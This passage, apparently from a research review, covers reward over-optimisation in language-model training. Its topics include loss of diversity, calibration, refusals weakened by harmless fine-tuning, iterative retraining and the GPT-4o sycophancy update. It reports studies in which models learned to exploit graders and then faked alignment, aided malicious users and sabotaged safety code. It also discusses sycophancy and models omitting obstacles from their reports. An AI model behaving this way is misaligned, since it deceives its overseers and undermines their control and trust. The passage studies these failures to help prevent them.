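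Targeted audits, which checked answers that the two proxies disagreed strongly about, gave a win rate of 73.1%, but the policy's drift raised the share of answers audited from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Per audit, targeted audits improved the win rate about as much as random audits. Two common alternatives, penalising length and using the lower of the two proxies' scores, gave win rates of 60.4% and 61.4%, both lower than with no audits.

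The audits used the gold score, so they could protect only the properties it measures. All the policies were also much smaller than current commercial models.

### Variety and the range of problems a model can solve

A reward model scores answers one at a time, so it doesn't measure how much a set of answers varies. Optimisation raises the average score by moving probability towards the highest-scoring answer, which reduces variety even if every score is correct. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found this loss in summarisation and instruction following. RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuned models, but their answers to any one prompt varied much less.

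Later work has concentrated on training with checkable answers, where a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs tests on its code. Researchers measure the range of problems that a model can solve by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%. But with seven or more attempts per problem, the original model has a higher average chance of solving a problem at least once. With 256 attempts, that chance is 99.7% for the original model and 50% for the trained one.

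Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but reduced the range of problems they could solve in many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. During one training run, the average success rate of a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

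Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' advantage. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. When the researchers made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, it recovered only a little of its lost range, so reduced randomness is only part of the cause. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions widened the small model's range.

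*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of this trade-off. It treats a model as a distribution over solution strategies that many problems share. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by an exponential factor, much as in the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A strategy that rarely works can therefore become very unlikely, even if it is the only one that solves certain problems.

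More recently, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. The starting models all already produced long reasoning before answering. Some of the gain from training came from finishing within the limit on output length. On problems where a trained model had gained from finishing more often under a short limit, it scored 68% and its starting model 44%. With a much longer limit, the starting model reached 80%. Where the starting model already finished nearly all its attempts, training mainly made correct answers more frequent.

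Yang also measured the net change in range, defined as the trained model's score on problems that its starting model failed in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in all eight. The net change was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, and averaged 0.3 points on physics. Training added little range on these tests, but caused no average net loss. Eight attempts are too few to detect the loss of solutions that occur once in a hundred attempts, where Yue and colleagues found the largest differences.

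Training on checkable answers can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but in at least one case it widened that range. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a model that writes formal specifications for programs. The trained model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts tested. Within 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed on only one that the starting model had solved. The gap was narrowing at 256 attempts, but the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve, so it had little room for further gains.

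### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early and widely cited example of calibration getting worse. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the error rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards.

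Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident even when the reward contains no errors. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, and gives its first choice a 70% probability, which matches how often that choice is right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the first choice earns 0.7 on average and the second earns 0.3. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of the first choice by exp(0.4/β). The probability of the first choice rises to 84% if β is 0.5 and to 100% with no penalty, although that choice is still right only 70% of the time.

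The lost calibration can be easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, largely corrected an RLHF model's probabilities by adjusting its sampling temperature, a single number that controls how extreme the probabilities are. The model had become overconfident, but its probabilities still held much of the information needed to tell likely answers from unlikely ones.

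Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, and a reward model may add its own bias to these statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. The Qwen-based proxy in the rent-seeking study similarly favoured invented details over honest uncertainty.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repaired stated confidence by adding it to the objective. Their model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

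y − (c − y)²

If the answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the model maximises it by stating c = p. The expected reward is then p², which is still highest for the answer most likely to be right. On a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, calibration error was 0.37 after training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after training with the new one, with almost the same accuracy. Developers can use the new reward here because they can check the answers. For open-ended advice, they would first need a way to decide whether the model was right.

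### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Many companies take a model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it for their own tasks. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that this can weaken refusals even if the training data are harmless. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers raised its rate of harmful responses to dangerous test requests from 0.3% to 16.1%. As *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, filters that screen training data for harmful content cannot catch these harmless examples.

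The same effect appeared in later tests with other data and models. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores between 0.20 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three Llama and Qwen models after harmless fine-tuning. The scores were between 0.04 and 0.15 when the researchers pruned weights involved in harmful responses before fine-tuning.

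The size of the loss varies widely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that compliance with harmful requests rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the loss from ordinary harmless data in their own tests as comparatively modest. Some earlier work attributes the worst losses to aggressive training settings, so neither result gives a typical rate.

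Guo and colleagues also explain why refusals can be more fragile than knowledge. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% after fine-tuning. In the model before safety training, a single direction in each part of the network accounted on average for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. This fits the idea that a few directions matter most for safety. After harmless fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the final layer was 11 times higher, while that of science answers had hardly changed. H therefore changed considerably during fine-tuning, so a forecast based on its starting value would have underestimated the risk from further updates.

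The fine-tuned models could still recognise dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues found that a signal favouring refusal still built up in the middle and later layers, but a stronger signal favouring compliance outweighed it before the output. A few safety examples restored refusals, so the damage may take little data to repair if someone tests for it after fine-tuning. A company that measures only performance on its own task would see an improvement and miss the loss of refusals.

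### When exploiting a grader leads to wider misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying side effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to exploit automatic graders, either in its prompt or in documents used for further pretraining, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed those exploits. Once the model had learned to exploit the graders, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials.

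Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but misconduct persisted when the model worked as an agent. Preventing the model from learning the exploits did work, as did using more varied safety training and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The last method, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced misconduct by 75% to 90% even though the model still exploited the grader almost every time. A likely explanation is that models associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it no longer counts as cheating, so learning it should not strengthen the other bad behaviour.

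Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread of misalignment and the benefit of inoculation in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded the model for exploiting the grader. Runs that learned to exploit it became more misaligned on average, while runs on a version with the exploits removed did not. With inoculation prompts, misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to exploit the grader.

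They also tried to provide the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such exploits as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke approvingly of exploits, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated opinions were a poor guide to how later training would change its behaviour.

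Preventing exploits takes continual work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a single training run in which developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks, even though they had checked the tasks before starting. Some of the tasks had revealed their own answers.

Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the exploits, all four learned to use them, but average misconduct across the tests was only 4% to 6% in the most misaligned runs. When the models learned about the exploits from documents instead, the average reached 12.8% in one run. Most of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65% of the time. Inoculation prompts had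 no clear benefit.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that learning to exploit graders led to essentially no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without telling the models about the exploits beforehand. Both learned to exploit the graders and did so in some unfamiliar settings too, but they scored close to zero on the six misconduct tests from Anthropic's study, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Forbidding exploits in the strongest terms during training might have made the model see them as a worse offence, but it did not produce wider misconduct either.

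The same two models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks may teach separate tricks instead of a general character, and that documents about exploits may make a model more likely to associate exploits with malice. They also concede that their training may have been too weak. One commenter on their report mentions several earlier, unpublished attempts that failed to produce the spread. If the commenter is right, the published studies probably overstate how often it happens.

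## What happens over repeated rounds of refitting and retraining

Most of the losses described so far happened in a single training run, but developers of commercial models usually repeat the cycle of refitting and retraining many times. Fresh judgements can correct errors that the previous policy exploited. But if the judges overlook the same property every time, each round may degrade it further, and a policy can carry the damage from one round into the next.

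### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of over-optimisation across rounds. In each round, they collected new comparisons from a gold model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and trained a new reward model from the same base model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

Anyone who repeats this loop has to make three choices, and the study compared several options for each.

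| Choice in each round | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | latest round only; a fixed number sampled from all rounds; all rounds pooled | pooling |
| Score to optimise | newest reward model; average or lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with averaged parameters | little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting policy | original model; last round's policy; a point between last round's start and its result | original model |

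In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original model. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at larger distances, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

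Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Some of this may come from quantity alone, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the others from 1,000. But fresh comparisons also helped, because reward models that used only the latest 1,000 did much better in round four than in round one with the same amount of data. Pooling needs no extra judgements, but it takes more computation, since the reward models process 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000.

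Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. After the policy's answers had become similar to those in the reward model's training data, the two distributions moved apart again, fastest in the first round. Refitting therefore makes the proxy reliable for a wider range of answers, but a policy that trains for long enough still moves outside that range.

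Further rounds are not guaranteed to close the gap. Ideally, the process would end at a reward model that stays the same when developers refit it to answers from the policy it produced. A theorem shows that repeated refitting converges quickly to such a point under three conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can violate this condition, because a small change in reward may make a very different policy optimal.

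### Policies that carry their errors forward

When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round. Both approaches sampled comparisons in the same way, so the starting point explains the difference. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of randomness. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and after prolonged optimisation the policy produces few alternatives.

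Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result partly helped. Gold scores rose steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar contrast for character traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed its trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model given that trait.

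In one set of experiments, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the answers or documents of the previous cycle's model. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. Only 12 of 270 runs on documents amplified a trait, and amplification in chat training was rare and fragile. Belief in luck grew in a series that began with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated one such run ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seeds, the trait never grew. For sycophancy, the trait grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when the researchers also retrained the first model.

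Preference training gave a different result. Each cycle used DPO to make a model prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When training continued from the predecessor, the model's belief in luck and its mystical, effusive tone grew stronger under a wide range of settings, and became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the original model, these traits mostly did not grow. In the one configuration where a trait did, it stopped after the second cycle.

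Continued preference training can also damage a model in ways that are easy to miss. With continued DPO, coherence ratings often stayed high while sentences became much shorter and more repetitive. In imitation runs that amplified a trait, the output instead tended to become incoherent, and one run ended in strings of emojis.

These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. The simulated preference also favoured the newest model every time, so the results show what steady pressure can do but don't measure how often real users apply it.

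### What restarts protect, and what they cost

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests why both studies favour restarts. One round multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β) and rescales. If each round starts from the last policy and penalises only the distance from that policy, the factors from all the rounds multiply:

continued: πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp((R₁ + … + Rₖ)/β)

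restarted: πₖ ∝ π₀ · exp(Rₖ/β)

Suppose every reward model overrates flattery by enough to double the odds of a flattering answer. After four rounds, those odds are 16 times their original level if each round continues from the last model, and twice their original level if each round restarts from the original model. A bias that all the reward models share adds up in full, whereas independent errors would partly cancel, and four of equal size would typically add up to about twice one of them. In Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, the pressure could even increase, because the preferred answers moved further from the rejected ones with every cycle.

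Real improvements add up in the same way, but a restart discards them, so the new policy has to relearn from the latest reward model whatever the previous policy had learned. Developers also have to run the full optimisation every round, when a continued policy might need only a short update. Wolf and colleagues suspect that starting from an intermediate point could match or overtake full restarts after more rounds.

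Repeated retraining can work well if the selection criterion is accurate. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which each generation of a 4-billion-parameter model attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle, and a program discarded every invalid plan. The researchers then fine-tuned that same generation on the valid plans collected so far. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two kinds of puzzle and by 401% in the third. Because the validity check was exact, it had no bias that could accumulate over the rounds. But the experiment measured only planning, so other abilities could have declined unnoticed.

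Restarts only partly protect unmeasured properties. They do not stop a trait from passing through the training data. In the imitation experiments, the mystical tone survived for at least 20 cycles, even though every cycle began from a clean model. Restarts also do not prevent the damage that a single round can do. In the rent-seeking experiments of the previous section, a single run of 600 steps made one policy deflect almost every factual question.

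### Models that judge their own answers

Human judgements are expensive, so some developers use the model's own judgements instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four answers to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5 against written criteria. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and used the new model to write and score answers in the next round. The first model in the table had been trained only on human-written examples and scoring exercises.

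| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length (first model = 1) | Agreement with human rankings | Hard science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% | 57.5% | 35.5% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% | 54.5% | 33.1% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% | 53.1% | 31.9% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new human labels, and in blind comparisons the researchers increasingly preferred its answers to those of a baseline. But its answers more than doubled in length and its accuracy fell on two knowledge tests, though not on a broader exam benchmark. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the higher win rate, since judges tend to favour longer answers. They did not test safety.

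Answers also grow when a separate reward model scores them. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of training without a length penalty produced repetitive answers about three times as long as GPT-4's. The model's win rate was 12% after adjusting for length, far below the unadjusted figure. Adding a length penalty to the objective largely prevented the growth.

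Further rounds can reverse the gains. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama model trained on a language model's judgements rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall, but they did not test this.

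### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a convergence theory for this kind of training. They simplify the judge: the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

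Each round therefore makes likely answers more likely. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that starts out giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% would then give the wrong answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

The main theorem limits how often the final model remains hesitant. After T rounds with n pairs of answers each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

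1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ measures how hesitant the starting model was: it is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer. The constants c and γ are the lowest confidence the model ever has in a favourite answer and the smallest gap, in log-probability, between a favourite and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a hesitant start soon stops mattering.

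The theorem's guarantee does not involve true quality. The model in the example satisfies it by a growing margin while becoming certain of a wrong answer and losing its calibration. Fu and colleagues prove only that the process corrects a lack of confidence, though they describe it as self-correction and as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Real self-judging could do better than the simplified version, though the theory gives no reason to expect that it will. A model that writes out an evaluation, as in the 2024 experiment, may use knowledge that its answer probabilities do not reflect.

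*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which an outside judge compares the current policy's answers. Its proof of convergence assumes that the policy's parameters stay within a set distance of their starting values and that a penalty ties the policy to a fixed reference. Without the penalty, the proof covers only a small region around the start. Here too, the policy converges to the best value of a training objective, which may leave out properties that matter.

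### When users' choices become training data

Repeated optimisation can happen without anyone fitting a reward model. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. If those pictures end up in the next model's training data, the users have selected what it learns from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. In their model, a user picks among K outputs with probabilities proportional to exp(r), where r is how much users like an output, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. When K is very large, one round gives

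pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

with the average taken over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, the total factor is exp(t · r), exactly as in RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of users picking their favourites are thus equivalent to one optimal training run with β = 0.1, and the optimisation becomes stronger every round although nobody has set a penalty.

The same formula shows how the loop can reduce variety. From one round to the next, the average of exp(r) rises by its variance divided by its mean, so it keeps rising as long as users like some of the remaining outputs more than others. In the limit, the model produces only the most popular outputs, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start.

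Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on small photographs from ten classes, such as planes and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and learned from a selection of 2,500. When the selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as planes, the model eventually produced almost nothing but planes. The classes also became less balanced when the selection favoured any image that the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

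Adding real photographs to each round's data kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Two-thirds of the training mixture was real, so a model that fits the mixture exactly gives every class at least two-thirds of its real share, however many rounds follow. Real data can protect a property this way only if the data have that property, and the protection weakens as selected outputs make up more of the mixture.

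The analysis assumes that users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, and identifies preference drift as a risk in addition to the loss of diversity. If users come to like whatever the model gives them, their new judgements may favour worse outputs instead of correcting the decline.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

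On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

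The update had changed the proxy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. A new signal can weaken the primary one's influence even if the primary one still works perfectly. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

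OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the automatic evaluations did not catch the problem and that the human testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial reacted positively, which persuaded the company to go ahead. The trial was a poor check on this change because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked an answer at the time. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy and to build more safeguards for honesty.

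The cause of a decline is not always so clear. Suppose that, after an update, a model does as well as before on most tests but more often fails to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The cause could be a reward for work that looks finished, since an answer that admits to a missing file looks less complete than one that doesn't. It could also be a side effect of training on unrelated tasks. To find out which, the developers would have to compare the rewards given to otherwise identical reports with and without the admission, and retrain the model with parts of the update removed.

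## Changing the objective as properties decline

Refitting a proxy to new judgements cannot protect a property the judges overlook, but developers can also change what the proxy measures, as YouTube did when it added watch time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their resource model to study when such changes lead to steady improvement.

### Reviewing the proxy at fixed intervals

In the extended model, a person reviews the system at fixed intervals. At each review, the person sees how the state of the world has changed so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. If the person replaces the proxy, the system starts raising the new score from the current state. Once the system is off, the state stops changing.

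Reviews alone do not guarantee any gain in true utility. By Proposition 3, a person who wants the best guaranteed result has to switch the system off immediately. The proof uses a system that raises a measured property at a tiny rate ε and lowers an unmeasured one at the rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, but if ε is small enough, true utility falls before the next review, however soon that review comes.

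Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the system is *efficient*, meaning that it moves to a state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy value while changing at least one property less and none more. In the recommender example, the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which both start at 2, while diversity and well-being start at 6. An efficient system would not jump to (3, 3, 0, 0), because (3, 3, 6, 6) is feasible and has the same proxy value. It may still take resources from diversity, but only to raise revenue or engagement.

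Real training is not always efficient in this sense. Fine-tuning on school mathematics made some language models refuse fewer dangerous requests, though nothing suggests that getting better at mathematics required losing those refusals. The guarantees that follow do not cover such losses.

### Including the properties that matter most now

By Theorem 3, if the proxy has room for J properties, the designer should choose the J with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most true utility per unit of resource in the current state. The proxy should value them as the true objective would if all other properties stayed at their current levels. If these J properties are strictly more sensitive than all the others, any efficient increase in the proxy within some region around the current state also increases true utility.

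The proof compares what the system gives up with what it gains. An efficient system never raises an unmeasured property, and it uses everything it takes from one to raise a measured property. If it moves x units of resource from a property with sensitivity b to one with sensitivity a, true utility changes by about

(a − b) · x

which is positive because a is larger than b. The sensitivities themselves change as the system moves, but the resulting error grows with x², so it cannot reverse the sign when x is small.

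In the recommender example, sensitivity at (2, 2, 6, 6) is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy should include revenue and engagement. If the system raises these two equally and lowers the other two equally, the guarantee lasts until all four properties equal 5, which is the best feasible state. A reviewer who switches the system off at that point keeps the whole gain, which would eventually be lost if the system kept optimising the same proxy.

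Proposition 4 also requires that the system be unable to leave the region of guaranteed improvement between two reviews. If it moved from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (7, 7, 1, 1) before the first review, true utility would be back at 16. In the model, the reviewer could repair this by making diversity and well-being the new proxy, since these would then be the most sensitive properties. Real losses may be harder to reverse, because users who have left an unpleasant platform may not come back. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the system must not hinder people from changing its proxy.

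### Trading the most sensitive property against the least

Following Theorem 3 can leave the system stuck far from the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 2 and well-being is at 9.38, so that the system is using all its resources and true utility is 15.38. A proxy limited to two properties cannot include all three of the most sensitive ones, which are revenue, engagement and diversity. If it includes revenue and engagement, an efficient system could raise both to 2.4 by taking resources only from diversity, which would fall to 0.69. True utility would drop to 14.87, even though the system could have taken those resources from well-being instead.

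The method in Proposition 5 avoids this by including only the most and least sensitive properties in the proxy and holding all the others fixed. Resources then move from the property where they add the least utility to the one where they add the most. Since the other properties don't change, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

The table shows this rule applied to the original starting point, assuming that the system finishes optimising each pair before the next review. Ties are broken arbitrarily.

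| Pair in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Engagement and revenue | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Well-being and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Improvement stops only when all sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility is concave and the cost function convex, which roughly means that each extra unit of a property is worth no more than the last and takes no fewer resources. Under these assumptions, no feasible state is better than the one where improvement stops.

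### What the reviewer has to know

Neth objects that this rule requires the measurements a proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Different properties enter the proxy at different times, so designers must in principle be able to measure all of them. They must also know each property's sensitivity, which depends on true utility. And they must hold the remaining properties fixed, which is hard if they cannot measure them.

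The objection is strongest against Proposition 5, because in the table well-being enters the proxy at the second step, so the platform would have to optimise it directly. Theorem 3 can require less. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), the proxy never needs to include diversity or well-being. The reviewer only has to recognise when they have become as sensitive as the other two properties, and an occasional survey might be enough for that, even if the platform could not survey users about every recommendation.

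The reviewer's estimates don't have to be exact either. At the start, revenue is three times as sensitive as diversity, so a rough estimate would rank them correctly. Close to the balance point, a mistake is easier to make but reduces true utility less. If the reviewer stops the system when revenue and engagement have reached 5.5 instead of 5, true utility is still 19.89. This doesn't help with a property that nobody has thought of.

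Neth also objects that the result assumes compactness, the condition described earlier that excludes every utility function with a lower bound. This objection seems less serious, because no feasible state in the recommender example has utility below zero. The steps in the table would therefore be the same if utility levelled off below zero.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a weaker rule, called "chill optimization", in which designers build the best proxy they can and optimise it until true utility starts to fall. They then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They don't need to measure true utility, only to tell whether it is rising or falling. The geometric stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a bound on the proxy's error in advance, whereas chill optimization relies on observing the decline.

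The weaker rule does not guarantee that the system will reach the best state, or even improve on the starting state, since true utility may fall from the first step. The rule also depends on someone recognising the decline, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or affects something hard to measure. The system then has to let people switch it off, and the organisation running it has to be willing to stop. Neth mentions that a failing policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons.

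Developers of language models have an advantage over policymakers because they can save copies of a model during training and return to one from before the decline. If they notice the decline before release, they mainly lose computing time. After release, they can withdraw the model but cannot undo the effects it has already had on users.

Even a clear decline may have a cause other than the optimisation. Neth's examples are natural disasters and hostile agents, which could lower true utility while the optimisation was still helping. Telling these causes apart requires a comparison with something that nobody optimised.

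### Milk yield and fertility in dairy cattle

For decades, breeders of US Holstein cattle selected mainly for milk production. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, but cows came to need about 30 more days to conceive. Lucy, a dairy scientist, attributes a major part of the decline in reproduction to changes such as larger farms and less skilled labour. However, the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same conditions as a selected line since 1964. Fertility fell only in the selected line, which is strong evidence that selection for milk lowered it.

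According to CDCB's *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, the decline slowed after 1994, when breeders gained a measure of how long cows stay productive. In 2003, the US genetic evaluation added daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. The review *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that this rate has increased since 2000 and that selection for fertility and health was a key factor. The observed rate rose more than its genetic component, so better management, including timed insemination, also contributed.

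Daughter pregnancy rate is itself a proxy, calculated from the time cows take to conceive. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* explains that the rate can improve because cows ovulate sooner after calving, need fewer inseminations or show stronger signs of heat.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

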